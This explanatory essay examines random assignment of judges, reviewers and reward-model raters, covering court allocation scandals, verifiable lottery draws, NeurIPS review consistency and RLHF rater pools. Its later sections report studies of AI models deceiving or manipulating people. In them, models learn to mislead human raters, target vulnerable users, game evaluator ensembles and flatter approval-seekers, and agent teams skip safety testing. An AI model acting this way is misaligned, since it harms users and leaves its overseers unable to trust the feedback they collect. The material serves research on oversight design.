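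In 2021 two senators raised concerns about the number of patent cases in single-judge court divisions. Public debate grew when opponents of federal policies filed lawsuits there, asking the judge to block those policies nationwide. The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, responded in March 2024 that any civil case seeking to block or compel state or federal action should go to a judge drawn from the whole district, according to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024). The committee that proposed this reasoned that having a courthouse nearby matters less when the ruling may affect an entire state or country.

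The policy turned out to be advisory, and the official memo, reproduced in *Federal Courts Now Require That Judicial Assignments Be Randomly Assigned District-Wide* (2024), told courts that it did not impair their authority or discretion. The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* suggests methods such as drawing from the whole district for some types of case or sharing a lone judge's cases with judges elsewhere. ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* notes that the policy doesn't cover criminal or bankruptcy cases. Critics also complained that it seemed to leave out patent cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Issues Guidance to Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy* (2024).

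Later that month David Godbey, the chief judge of the Northern District of Texas, wrote to Senator Chuck Schumer that the district's judges had decided not to change how they assigned cases. A court can run an honest lottery and still let litigants choose their judge, because it also decides how many judges are in the pool.

### Do American appeal courts draw their panels at random?

Federal appeals go to panels of three judges, and legal scholars long assumed that the courts formed these panels at random. Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, tested this with the calendars of all 12 regional appeals courts from September 2008 to August 2013, which listed 10,364 panels. They simulated random assignment 100,000 times, using the same judges and giving each about the same share of the work as in reality. They then compared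 the number of Republican appointees on each panel in the simulations and in the real courts.

They measured the difference with a chi-squared test. For panels with zero, one, two and three Republican appointees, it adds up

(actual number − expected number)² ÷ expected number

A lottery would have given the Ninth Circuit about 442 panels with no Republican appointee and 999 with exactly one. The court actually had 505 and 900, and these differences add 9.0 and 9.8 to the chi-square statistic. The full statistic was 21.8, and a true lottery would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. Three other circuits also failed the test at a 10% threshold. If all 12 circuits assigned panels by a true lottery, four or more would fail less than 3% of the time.

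But some courts draw a panel once and have it sit for several days. Corrigan-Gibbs and Winstein (2014), in *Some of the math in the November 8, 2014 draft*, objected to an earlier version of the study because it counted each of those days as a new draw. This makes an unusual panel look less likely to be chance than it is, just as recording one coin toss three times would turn a single head into three in a row. They also showed that the draft ran so many tests that more than eight of the 12 courts would have failed at least one by chance, while the draft had flagged seven.

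The published study ran one main test per court, but still counted repeat sittings. When Chilton and Levy removed any panel whose members had sat together in the previous seven days, 6,675 panels remained and only the Second and Ninth Circuits failed. Two or more courts would fail by chance 34% of the time. Chilton and Levy prefer their original count because a court might keep some trios together longer than others, which would not be random either. But the smaller count is a better test of the draw itself, and it is only weak evidence against the courts.

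Chilton and Levy don't suspect cheating. Courts have to work around holidays, conflicts of interest and the preferences of semi-retired judges. *Are panels really random?* (2017) reports that Levy also interviewed 35 judges and senior administrators at five circuits and concluded that strictly random selection "is a myth". In *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, she argues that courts can have valid reasons to depart from random selection.

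The same freedom can also determine how cases are decided. Wiggin and Dana's *How Fair Are Appellate Panel Selections* describes scholars' findings that Elbert Tuttle, chief judge of the Fifth Circuit in the 1960s, put at least two liberal judges on each panel to ensure the court enforced desegregation. A chief judge who opposed desegregation could have used the same method to prevent it.

A statistical test can reveal a habit like Tuttle's, but it would miss someone who rigged the draw for one important case in five years, among hundreds of fair draws. To catch that, outsiders have to be able to check each draw individually.

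### Software that nobody outside could check

Bulgarian courts used software to allocate cases at random, but the European Commission's *Bulgaria* (2016) reports that inspections confirmed people could get around it. In late 2014 a scandal broke out over how the Sofia City Court had allocated two insolvency cases, one involving the country's fourth-largest bank. The court said internet problems had stopped it from sending the record of the first draw in the bank case to the Supreme Judicial Council, which manages the courts. BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System* reports that the council found no evidence of such problems.

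The investigative website Bivol found that one juror at the same court had been assigned to 24 of a single judge's 27 cases. Even if the juror had a 50% chance of joining each case, the probability of 24 or more assignments would be about 1 in 40,000.

Bulgaria introduced a central system for allocating court cases in October 2015. It publishes each result immediately and records who did what. But in 2020 an audit found security holes that could allow unauthorised changes, and found that a user at one court could allocate another court's cases. *Sofia City Prosecutor's Office opens an investigational proceeding* (Prosecutor's Office of Bulgaria, 2020) adds that the auditors didn't have full access to the server, so they couldn't establish whether anyone had broken in. Publishing the results gave outsiders little protection, because they can't tell a rigged result from a random one by looking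 at it.

Poland's justice ministry built SLPS, the software that assigns cases to judges. The current minister, Waldemar Żurek, has said that, according to IT specialists, one person in the ministry could determine which judge got which case (300Polityka, *Żurek*, 2025). State auditors found that the unfinished system couldn't ensure a random and even allocation. Mazur's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* describes how campaigners spent almost four years trying to find out how the system worked before Poland's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the algorithm could count as public information.

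The ministry then published a 46-page description, according to Moje Państwo. It has not had to publish the source code, and a court accepted that doing so would threaten security, according to Watchdog Polska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*. Even with the code, outsiders would have to trust that the ministry was running that version and had not chosen the random numbers itself.

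A Warsaw court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a judge could be part of a lawful tribunal if software had drawn her as a replacement after a court committee released the original judge from her cases. Advocate General Dean Spielmann, who advised the Court of Justice, saw the main problem in the committee's decision, since Polish law did not require the committee to follow set criteria or give reasons (reported in EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*). In October 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that a court with a redrawn judge counts as independent and impartial. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that the Court also said such a system needs transparent rules that prevent arbitrary use and outside interference.

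The judges of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal voted to assign panels to waiting cases alphabetically, as Gazeta.pl's *Nowa uchwała TK. Składy sędziów będą przydzielane do spraw alfabetycznie* reports. This method is easy for outsiders to check, but it is also predictable, and a good draw has to be impossible to predict beforehand as well as easy to check afterwards.

### A draw that anyone can repeat

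The simplest such draw takes place in front of witnesses. To choose a judge to investigate Bulgaria's prosecutor general, officials drew lots among 22 judges with the media present, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *Judges and prosecutors to conduct checks and investigate one another*. A draw by computer can be just as open if the organiser follows four steps:

1. Publish a numbered list of the pool and the exact rule that turns a number into a panel.
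2. Choose a secret number and publish its "fingerprint", which commits the organiser to that number without revealing it.
3. Wait for a public random number that nobody controls, such as the result of a particular national lottery draw named in advance.
4. Reveal the secret number, so that anyone can check it against the fingerprint, combine it with the public number and work out the panel.

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody has a practical way to recover the text from the string or find another text that gives the same one. If the organiser later reveals a different number, its fingerprint won't match.

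Suppose the lab draws three reviewers from a pool of ten. There are 120 possible trios, which it lists in order from trio 0 (members 1, 2 and 3) to trio 119 (members 8, 9 and 10). The published rule is to add the secret number to the lottery number, divide by 120 and use the remainder. The secret number is 7,461 and the lottery number turns out to be 905,182. Their sum is 912,643, which leaves a remainder of 43 when divided by 120. Trios 0 to 35 all include member 1, and trios 36 to 42 start with members 2 and 3, so trio 43 is members 2, 4 and 5.

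The lab can't choose a secret number that favours its friends, because it doesn't yet know the lottery number. Someone who rigged the lottery couldn't aim for a particular panel either, because they wouldn't know the secret number. The draw is fair unless the same people control both numbers.

A real secret number would have to be much longer than four digits, because anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all 10,000 four-digit numbers and see which one matched. The lab could also refuse to reveal the number if it disliked the panel. The rules should treat a refusal as a rejected application, because holding a second draw would let the lab choose between two panels.

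The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, picks a committee in a similar way. It publishes a numbered list of volunteers, then combines public numbers such as lottery results to choose among them.

### Checking the draw without exposing the panel

If anyone can work out who is on the panel before it decides, people who want to bribe its members can too. The organiser could withhold the secret number until after the verdict, but would then be the only person who knew who was on the panel, and could leak or sell the names.

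A verifiable random function solves this by letting each member of the pool hold a private draw. Each member creates two linked codes, a private key and a public key, and registers the public one. When the public random number comes out, the member's computer combines it with the private key to produce a result between 0 and 1 and a proof. Nobody can calculate the result without the private key, but once the member shows the proof, anyone with the public key can confirm that no other result was possible.

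With 100 people in the pool, the rule could be that anyone with a result below 0.03 serves. A member who gets 0.017 knows they are on the panel and can prove it when they submit their verdict. Registration has to close before the public number comes out, or a member could keep creating new keys until one gave a result below 0.03.

This method has drawbacks. It would select three people on average, but fewer than three 42% of the time. The lab could raise the limit to 0.10 and count only the verdicts of the three members with the lowest results. It would then have too few reviewers only 0.2% of the time, but about ten people would have to do the work of three. They would also have to work separately, since meeting would reveal who they were. A member who wanted a bribe could also use the proof to show a briber that they had been selected.

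Algorand, the digital currency described earlier, selects its committees this way. Each user's chance of selection is proportional to how much of the currency they hold, so opening extra accounts doesn't improve their odds. Selected users reveal themselves only when they send a signed message containing their vote and proof. By the time an attacker can identify them, they have finished their task, and a newly selected committee takes the next step.

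Algorand relies on large committees and on honest users holding more than two thirds of the money. If 33 of the 100 people in the lab's pool were dishonest, which is just within Algorand's limit, a panel of three would have a dishonest majority 25% of the time, even with perfect cryptography.

### Rigging everything except the draw

Cryptography can prove that the lab followed its published rule, but not that the lab put the right people in the pool. In skating, national federations could keep choosing partisan judges even when the union dropped some judges' marks at random. One way to check the pool is to compare it with everyone qualified to join it. Suppose 30% of qualified experts have worked for an AI company, but 45 of the 100 people in the pool have. A pool chosen without regard to employment would include 45 or more such people only about one time in 900. The difference might still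 have an innocent cause, such as those experts being more likely to volunteer. The test also can't detect bias involving a trait that nobody has recorded, such as friendship with the lab's managers.

A lab could also hold several valid draws and use only the one it liked. A public register of every draw, including cancelled ones, would make this harder. An outsider could test for it by ranking all the possible panels from most lenient to strictest, using reviewers' verdicts on the same old cases. With one fair draw per case, about half of the panels should come from the more lenient half of the ranking. If the lab secretly draws twice and keeps the more lenient panel, about three quarters should. If the outsider accused the lab whenever at least 15 of 20 panels came from the lenient half, they would wrongly accuse an honest lab 2% of the time and catch the cheating lab 62% of the time. However,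 20 releases could take years. The outsider should also set the threshold before seeing the results, to avoid the draft study's mistake of running many tests and reporting the ones that failed.

Finally, the lab could remove people after a fair draw by claiming that they were unavailable or had a conflict of interest. Chilton and Levy's data can't show whether this happened in the appeal courts, because it records only the judges who sat, not those originally scheduled. An outsider would need both the original list and the list of those who served. Suppose the lab has drawn 60 reviewers over several years, half of them strict and half lenient, and has excused 12. If strictness didn't affect who was excused, about six of those 12 would be strict, and ten or more would be strict only 1% of the time. The lab should also use the original random number to set the order of substitutes, so that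 it can't choose the replacement when it removes a strict reviewer.

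## How much does the verdict then depend on who was drawn?

A fair draw gives every applicant the same chance of getting each overseer, but overseers may judge the same case very differently. If one overseer decides every case, nobody can tell how much the verdicts depend on that person. When similar cases are randomly assigned to many overseers, comparing their results shows how differently they judge.

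American immigration courts, which decide whether people who say they fled persecution can stay in the country, provide a large and serious example. Within each court, administrators share out cases to even the workload, mostly by an automated process and without regard to the strength of the claims. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, examined about 140,000 decisions by 225 judges from January 2000 to August 2004. They compared how often judges in the same court granted asylum to applicants of the same nationality, counting only judges with at least 50 such cases:

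| Court and applicants | Strictest judge | Court average | Most lenient judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 52% | 84% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |

Chance can't explain gaps this wide. The strictest Los Angeles judge heard 117 Chinese cases. If that judge had been as likely to grant asylum as the court as a whole, the judge's grant rate would have fallen between 27% and 45% about 95% of the time.

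The table shows extremes, but many other judges were also far from the average. In Los Angeles, Miami and New York, about a third of judges had overall grant rates more than 50% above or below their court's average. For a court that grants 40% of claims, that means a rate below 20% or above 60%. Some smaller courts were more consistent. None of the four judges in Baltimore or the four in Orlando differed that much from their colleagues.

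Asylum grant rates still vary widely between judges in the same city. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a research group that collects court data, reports that judges' grant rates over six years ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. Some of this spread may reflect which cases judges heard and when, because the figures combine all nationalities and the national grant rate fell sharply towards the end of the period.

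### Two committees, the same papers

Only one judge hears each case, so grant rates can't show whether two judges would agree about a particular person. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, has twice tested agreement directly by having two committees review the same papers.

In 2014 the organisers split the reviewers at random into two committees and had both review the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

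Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger version from 2021. The organisers picked 10% of papers at random, found twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and split those reviewers at random between two copies. The reviewers didn't know about the experiment. Of the 882 papers that reached the review stage, both committees accepted 99, neither accepted 580, and they disagreed on 203, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on about 35%.

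One committee would therefore have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Yet the two sets of committees accepted almost the same number of papers, 206 and 195. Reviewers can approve cases at similar rates and still disagree about many of them, so the asylum figures may understate how much depends on the judge.

Not all of this disagreement was serious. When the organisers later showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, 48% of those who answered said the paper was a borderline case. Another 45% stood by their own decision, and 7% thought the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found a significant problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, and this kind of disagreement would matter most in a safety review.

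### Unequal treatment and second chances

Under the law, judges are supposed to decide similar cases alike. The asylum lottery gives all applicants the same odds before the draw, which is one possible defense of it, but equal odds don't help a Colombian who draws the strictest judge in Miami and may be deported to face persecution. Letting an official choose the judge wouldn't solve this, since the official could send unpopular applicants to the strictest one.

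Applicants who can try again have a different incentive, because they can improve their chances without bribing a reviewer. The 2021 experiment gave authors two chances at once, because the organisers accepted a paper if either committee did, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. A single committee accepted 23% of the papers on average, but 34% were accepted by at least one of the two, a gain of 11 percentage points.

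Authors also responded to the extra chance. After seeing their first reviews, authors outside the experiment were 45% more likely to withdraw their papers than authors with two committees. Some authors with two committees said they would write a detailed reply only to the committee that gave higher scores. An AI lab that could withdraw and resubmit a model would have the same incentive.

If an institution uses two panels, it also has to decide what happens when they disagree. If NeurIPS had required both committees to approve a paper, it would have accepted 11% of the duplicated papers instead of 34%.

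### What greater consistency costs

The verdict depends less on who was drawn when the panel is larger. If 70 of the 100 people on the invented lab's list would approve a particular model, two reviewers drawn separately would disagree about 42% of the time. Two panels of three would disagree 34% of the time, and two panels of seven 21%, but a panel of seven needs the work of four more people than a panel of three.

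Another remedy is to adjust for reviewers who are known to be strict or lenient. Cortes and Lawrence describe the calculation that NeurIPS used in 2014:

score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's general leniency + reviewer's own opinion of the paper

If a reviewer tends to score papers one point lower than other reviewers would, the organisers add a point. But differences in leniency contributed only 0.24 to the variance in scores, compared with 1.28 from reviewers' shared view of the papers and 1.27 from their personal opinions. Adjusting for leniency therefore removed less than a tenth of the variation. It might achieve more in the asylum courts, where some judges are far stricter than others, but asylum is either granted or refused, so there is no score to adjust. A court could instead send a very strict or very lenient judge's decisions for a second opinion.

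Averaging several reviewers' scores reduces the effect of personal opinions. According to the model, the average scores of two committees with k reviewers each should have a correlation of

1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27/k)

Cortes and Lawrence's model predicts a correlation between committees' scores of 0.50 with one reviewer each, 0.75 with three, 0.83 with five and 0.91 with ten, so each extra reviewer helps less than the last. The real committees had at least three reviewers per paper, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence treat this as consistent with their model because they compare it with the single-reviewer prediction of 0.50. Committees evidently disagree more than the model predicts, perhaps because reviewers who discuss a paper influence one another.

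Shared standards could reduce disagreement without adding reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence suggest scoring clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately, then combining the scores by a rule the whole conference has agreed on. Otherwise one reviewer may care mostly about rigour and another about originality. For asylum, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend better training and stronger, more independent appeals. They don't recommend quotas, which could equalise judges' grant rates without making the judges agree about who deserves asylum. *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that the immigration law expert Stephen Legomsky also cautioned against drastic responses to the disparities.

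Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers according to their number of references. They add that if mistakes are unavoidable, some variation may be useful, because it stops reviewers from rejecting the same kind of good paper every time. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues warn that a judge with an unusual grant rate may be the one deciding fairly, in which case adjusting that judge's decisions towards the average would make them worse.

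Shared standards also make reviewers easier to predict. If all 100 reviewers follow the same checklist, an AI system can prepare for it without knowing who will be drawn. The lab should therefore standardise what reviewers must check, such as whether a dangerous capability appears in testing, but let each reviewer choose how to investigate.

An institution can also make verdicts more uniform by replacing the people who disagree. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that the Trump administration removed immigration judges with high grant rates. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) counts 279 judges who were fired or resigned over two fiscal years, from a bench that began with 735. By June 2026 the courts were denying 94% of claims. When nearly all judges deny nearly all claims, the outcome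 depends much less on which judge an applicant draws. Changes in policy and case mix probably contributed to the rise in denials, and most long-serving judges also became stricter.

An institution can measure how much its reviewers disagree by giving some cases to two panels. At NeurIPS, doing this for 10% of papers added about 10% to the reviewing work. A lab with 20 releases would duplicate only two cases at that rate and learn almost nothing, so it would do better to have everyone in the pool judge the same old cases and compare their verdicts.

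### What chance can't know

Random assignment also discards whatever the person choosing knew. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), a separate study by the team that ran the Gujarat audit experiment, measured a loss of this kind in government inspections. An Indian environmental regulator normally decided which plants to inspect. The researchers doubled the rate of inspection at a group of plants and required the regulator to allocate the extra visits at random. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly.

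The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's own choices. Duflo and colleagues used the results to build a model of how the regulator picked its targets. They found that half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections targeted by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

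The lottery in this study chose whom to inspect rather than the inspectors, so the threefold difference doesn't estimate what a lab would lose by drawing its reviewers at random. The corresponding loss for a lab would come from ignoring which reviewers understand the case. At the AAAI conference, a lottery that took expertise into account lost very little.

A regulator could also separate the two kinds of choice, using its judgement to decide which plants or AI models need the closest inspection and then drawing the inspectors by lot. A captured regulator could still leave a friend's plant alone, but reserving some inspections for randomly chosen plants would limit this. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor, so better monitoring would make its choices more useful.

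### When everyone expects someone else to check

Larger panels have another drawback. The calculations above assume that each person works as hard in a group as alone, but people tend to make less effort in a group, which psychologists call "social loafing". They also tend to leave problems for others to deal with, which psychologists call "diffusion of responsibility".

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* summarises several experiments in which people monitored automated systems. In two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. In other studies, people checked automated decisions in a chemical plant less often when they had a partner. In one of these, the two partners together checked no more decisions than one person working alone.

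A modest drop in effort can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. If one reviewer working alone has a 70% chance of finding a fault, two who work equally hard and independently have a 91% chance that at least one will find it. If sharing the job lowers each reviewer's chance to 45%, the pair's chance falls back to about 70%.

Teams of AI agents can have a similar problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible. Each team had eight programmers and a manager who divided up the work.

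The teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' software did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, about 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the remaining two. Teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. The average gap across all five models was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 when the researchers compared runs that were alike in these three respects. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility caused most of the gap, although the researchers didn't control these behaviours experimentally.

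Telling every programming agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. Appointing one agent as safety lead for the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. In a second task, the agents had to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. A safety lead alone helped less consistently there, but was more reliable when combined with a written specification. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and their agents were building something together, whereas members of a review panel all judge the same evidence.

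The invented lab could still try the idea by making one member of each panel responsible for confirming that somebody has repeated the most important tests. It should draw that person by lot and keep the name secret, as it does for the rest of the panel.

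## Would random assignment protect the ratings that train AI models?

A juror or an auditor can decide a case, but one rater's choice has almost no effect because the lab combines it with thousands of others to train a reward model. Someone who wants to influence that model therefore has to slant many choices or find a subject that only a few people rate.

### How labs hand out the work

Large AI companies get most of their raters through contractors. Someone who works with the raters estimates that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten firms (The Nation, 2025). Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI has thousands of contractors.

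The data company Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes how one of them went through an interview with an AI, a background check and the installation of monitoring software. She then joined a chat channel where several hundred people were writing questions, ideal answers and marking criteria for others to review. Managers never told her whose model she was training. This makes it harder for a worker to offer her services to a briber, but hundreds of people in one channel can easily compare answers.

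Some pools are much smaller. *Omni-Reward* (2025) used a small group of PhD students and discarded 15% of its samples because the students couldn't agree on them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) hired 3,603 people in five countries through a labelling company. Half completed 26 conversations or fewer, and the busiest completed 249.

Often only one person judges each pair of answers. The public dataset MultiPref has four judgements per pair, from a pool of 227 people. *ResponseRank* (2025) used only one randomly chosen judgement per pair from this dataset, to imitate how labs usually collect ratings.

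Labs seldom publish how they match raters to answers, but the match is usually already unpredictable to the model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the paid rater who will judge it.

A lab may also get fewer independent opinions than it pays for, because some raters use AI to do the work. Cox reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for this, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) says the agencies audit their workers for it. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) paid people to label posts about well-being. The study banned AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied text, but still concluded that no protocol could completely rule out AI use.

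If many raters consult the same chatbot, the lab can pick a different person each time and still get the same opinion. In *TaP* (2025), AI raters agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for human raters. Even raters who follow the rules may give similar ratings if the lab shows them an AI's suggestion first, since *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people anchor on such suggestions. There seems to be little public evidence on how often raters copy each other directly. Disagreement between raters is also a poor test of honesty, because even one person's ratings can change. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time.

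### What the model can learn about its raters

Training makes a model more likely to give answers that earn approval. For a prompt x and an answer a, the approval it can expect is

the sum, over all raters, of P(rater given x) × (chance that the rater approves a)

If the lab draws at random from N raters without regard to the prompt, each has a 1/N chance of rating a given answer. The model can then gain only by raising its average rating across all of them. If something in the prompt makes one rater more likely than another, the model can learn to answer differently for each, even without their names.

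Suppose the invented lab has two raters, who approve answers at these rates:

| | Confident answer | Cautious answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A | 90% | 50% |
| Rater B | 30% | 80% |

If A rates every medical question and B every legal one, the subject of a question shows who will rate the answer. The model learns to be confident about medicine and cautious about law, and the raters approve 85% of its answers. If the lab instead picks a rater at random for each question, the raters approve 60% of confident answers and 65% of cautious ones, so the model learns to be cautious about everything. This is an improvement if A's preference for confident answers is only a matter of taste, because the model no longer learns it, but it discards useful knowledge if A is a doctor who can tell that the confident answers are right.

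Random assignment does more against bribery. Suppose a government bribes one of 100 raters, and the training data includes 500 comparisons about that government. The government controls all 500 if the bribed rater handles the whole subject, but only about five if the lab spreads them among the raters at random. Controlling five would move an even split to 50.5% in the government's favor. This works only if raters can't choose their own tasks. It also does nothing against someone who captures the contractor or the person who writes the rating guidelines, because either one can influence every rater at once.

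### Errors the whole pool shares

Now suppose 70 of the 100 raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one. By the reward model formula given earlier, the flattering answer scores about 0.85 higher, no matter how the lab assigns raters to questions. Collecting more ratings would help the lab measure this preference more precisely but wouldn't correct it.

Raters seem to share this weakness. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and others, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

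Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure how much harder training makes a model to judge. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 freelancers judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The passage task had two versions, with different reward models:

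| Task | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after | Raters whose error rate rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, specialised reward model | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 71% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 90% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, but their wrong answers became more convincing. Since most raters got worse, drawing different raters would have helped little. A larger panel could even have made things worse. If raters judged independently and all wrong answers were equally convincing, a majority of three would have approved 37% of the wrong answers in the first row before training and 72% afterwards.

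These figures probably exaggerate what happens in ordinary training. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models weren't given the passages at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. When the researchers repeated the training for the second row with a newer model, full passages and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%.

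They didn't repeat the human study or test the other two rows, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But their result suggests that a lab should first make sure raters and reward models have the evidence they need, because choosing raters at random can't make up for a missing passage.

Evidence alone may not be enough either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. They answered 74% of the questions correctly, or 73% if the AI had also suggested what to look up, so they would have done about as well by accepting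 all of its answers.

Researching a question made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, although their confidence rose more when it was right. When they found nothing against the answer, many treated that as evidence for it. The participants weren't experts, and specialists might do better. But choosing raters at random from a pool of similar people would mostly select others with the same habit. A lab could instead ask some raters to research the question before they see the model's answer.

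Experiments with automated judges show the same limit. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining several reward models made them harder to exploit but didn't solve the problem, because the models made similar mistakes. Combinations worked better when the reward models had differed from the start of their training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several AI evaluators kept earning higher scores while its accuracy on maths problems fell. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share, so a lab can't use it to find shared mistakes. Recruiting raters with different backgrounds should therefore help more than randomly assigning raters who think alike.

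### When the model can tell who is rating

Williams and colleagues studied models trained on approval from the person they are talking to. They used simulated users, some of whom talked to a therapy chatbot about harmful wishes, such as returning to drugs. In one version, only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging such wishes. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from background details in the conversation and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

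The researchers then used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but no version of the filter worked best in every case, and in a ticket-booking task the model replaced open lies with subtler steering. Adding standard safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change in the models.

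Hiding who the user is would have made this strategy unprofitable. Suppose a harmful answer gains g in approval from susceptible users and loses c from everyone else. If s is the share of susceptible users and the model can't tell them apart, the harmful answer pays only when

s × g > (1 − s) × c

The gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss if s is 2%, but only more than three times the loss if s is 25%. Concealment therefore protects much better against a rare weakness than a common one.

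Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this directly in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained a small model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and varied the share of such users from zero to 50%. They then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault.

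Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault writers that they weren't in the wrong. When the users' wishes were hidden during training, that figure rose by three or four percentage points for every ten-point increase in the share of approval-seekers, and didn't change when there were no approval-seekers. Explicitly asking for honesty gave writers almost no protection, since the rate rose by 11 points for those who asked and 13 for those who made no request.

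When the model could see what each user wanted, it instead sided with at least 96% of the approval-seekers, whether or not they were at fault. It sided with other at-fault writers less often than before training. Neither version became better at basing its answer on who was at fault.

So hiding the users' wishes replaced a large distortion for some people with a smaller one for everybody. A lab might reasonably prefer that, because any tester can encounter a fault that affects everybody, while a tester who doesn't resemble the targeted users may never see a fault that affects only them. But standard tests missed the general shift, and Zhang and colleagues found it only by separating writers who were at fault from those who weren't. Their users were simulated and most of their runs used one model, so the effect could be a quite different size with real raters.

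### When the rater wrote the prompt

The hardest rater to hide from a model is the user it is talking to. The user's messages may reveal their opinions, job, mood and level of knowledge, and the same person then rates the response. Choosing users at random doesn't help, because the model gets these clues after the user is chosen.

Paid raters can create the same problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways Meta collected ratings for its social chatbots. Raters either read an existing conversation and judged the latest reply, or chatted with the model themselves and judged each reply as it came. The second method gave the model a chance to learn about the raters. Meta relied mainly on trained raters because signals from ordinary users were noisy, but it selected some training examples using predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up or keep talking.

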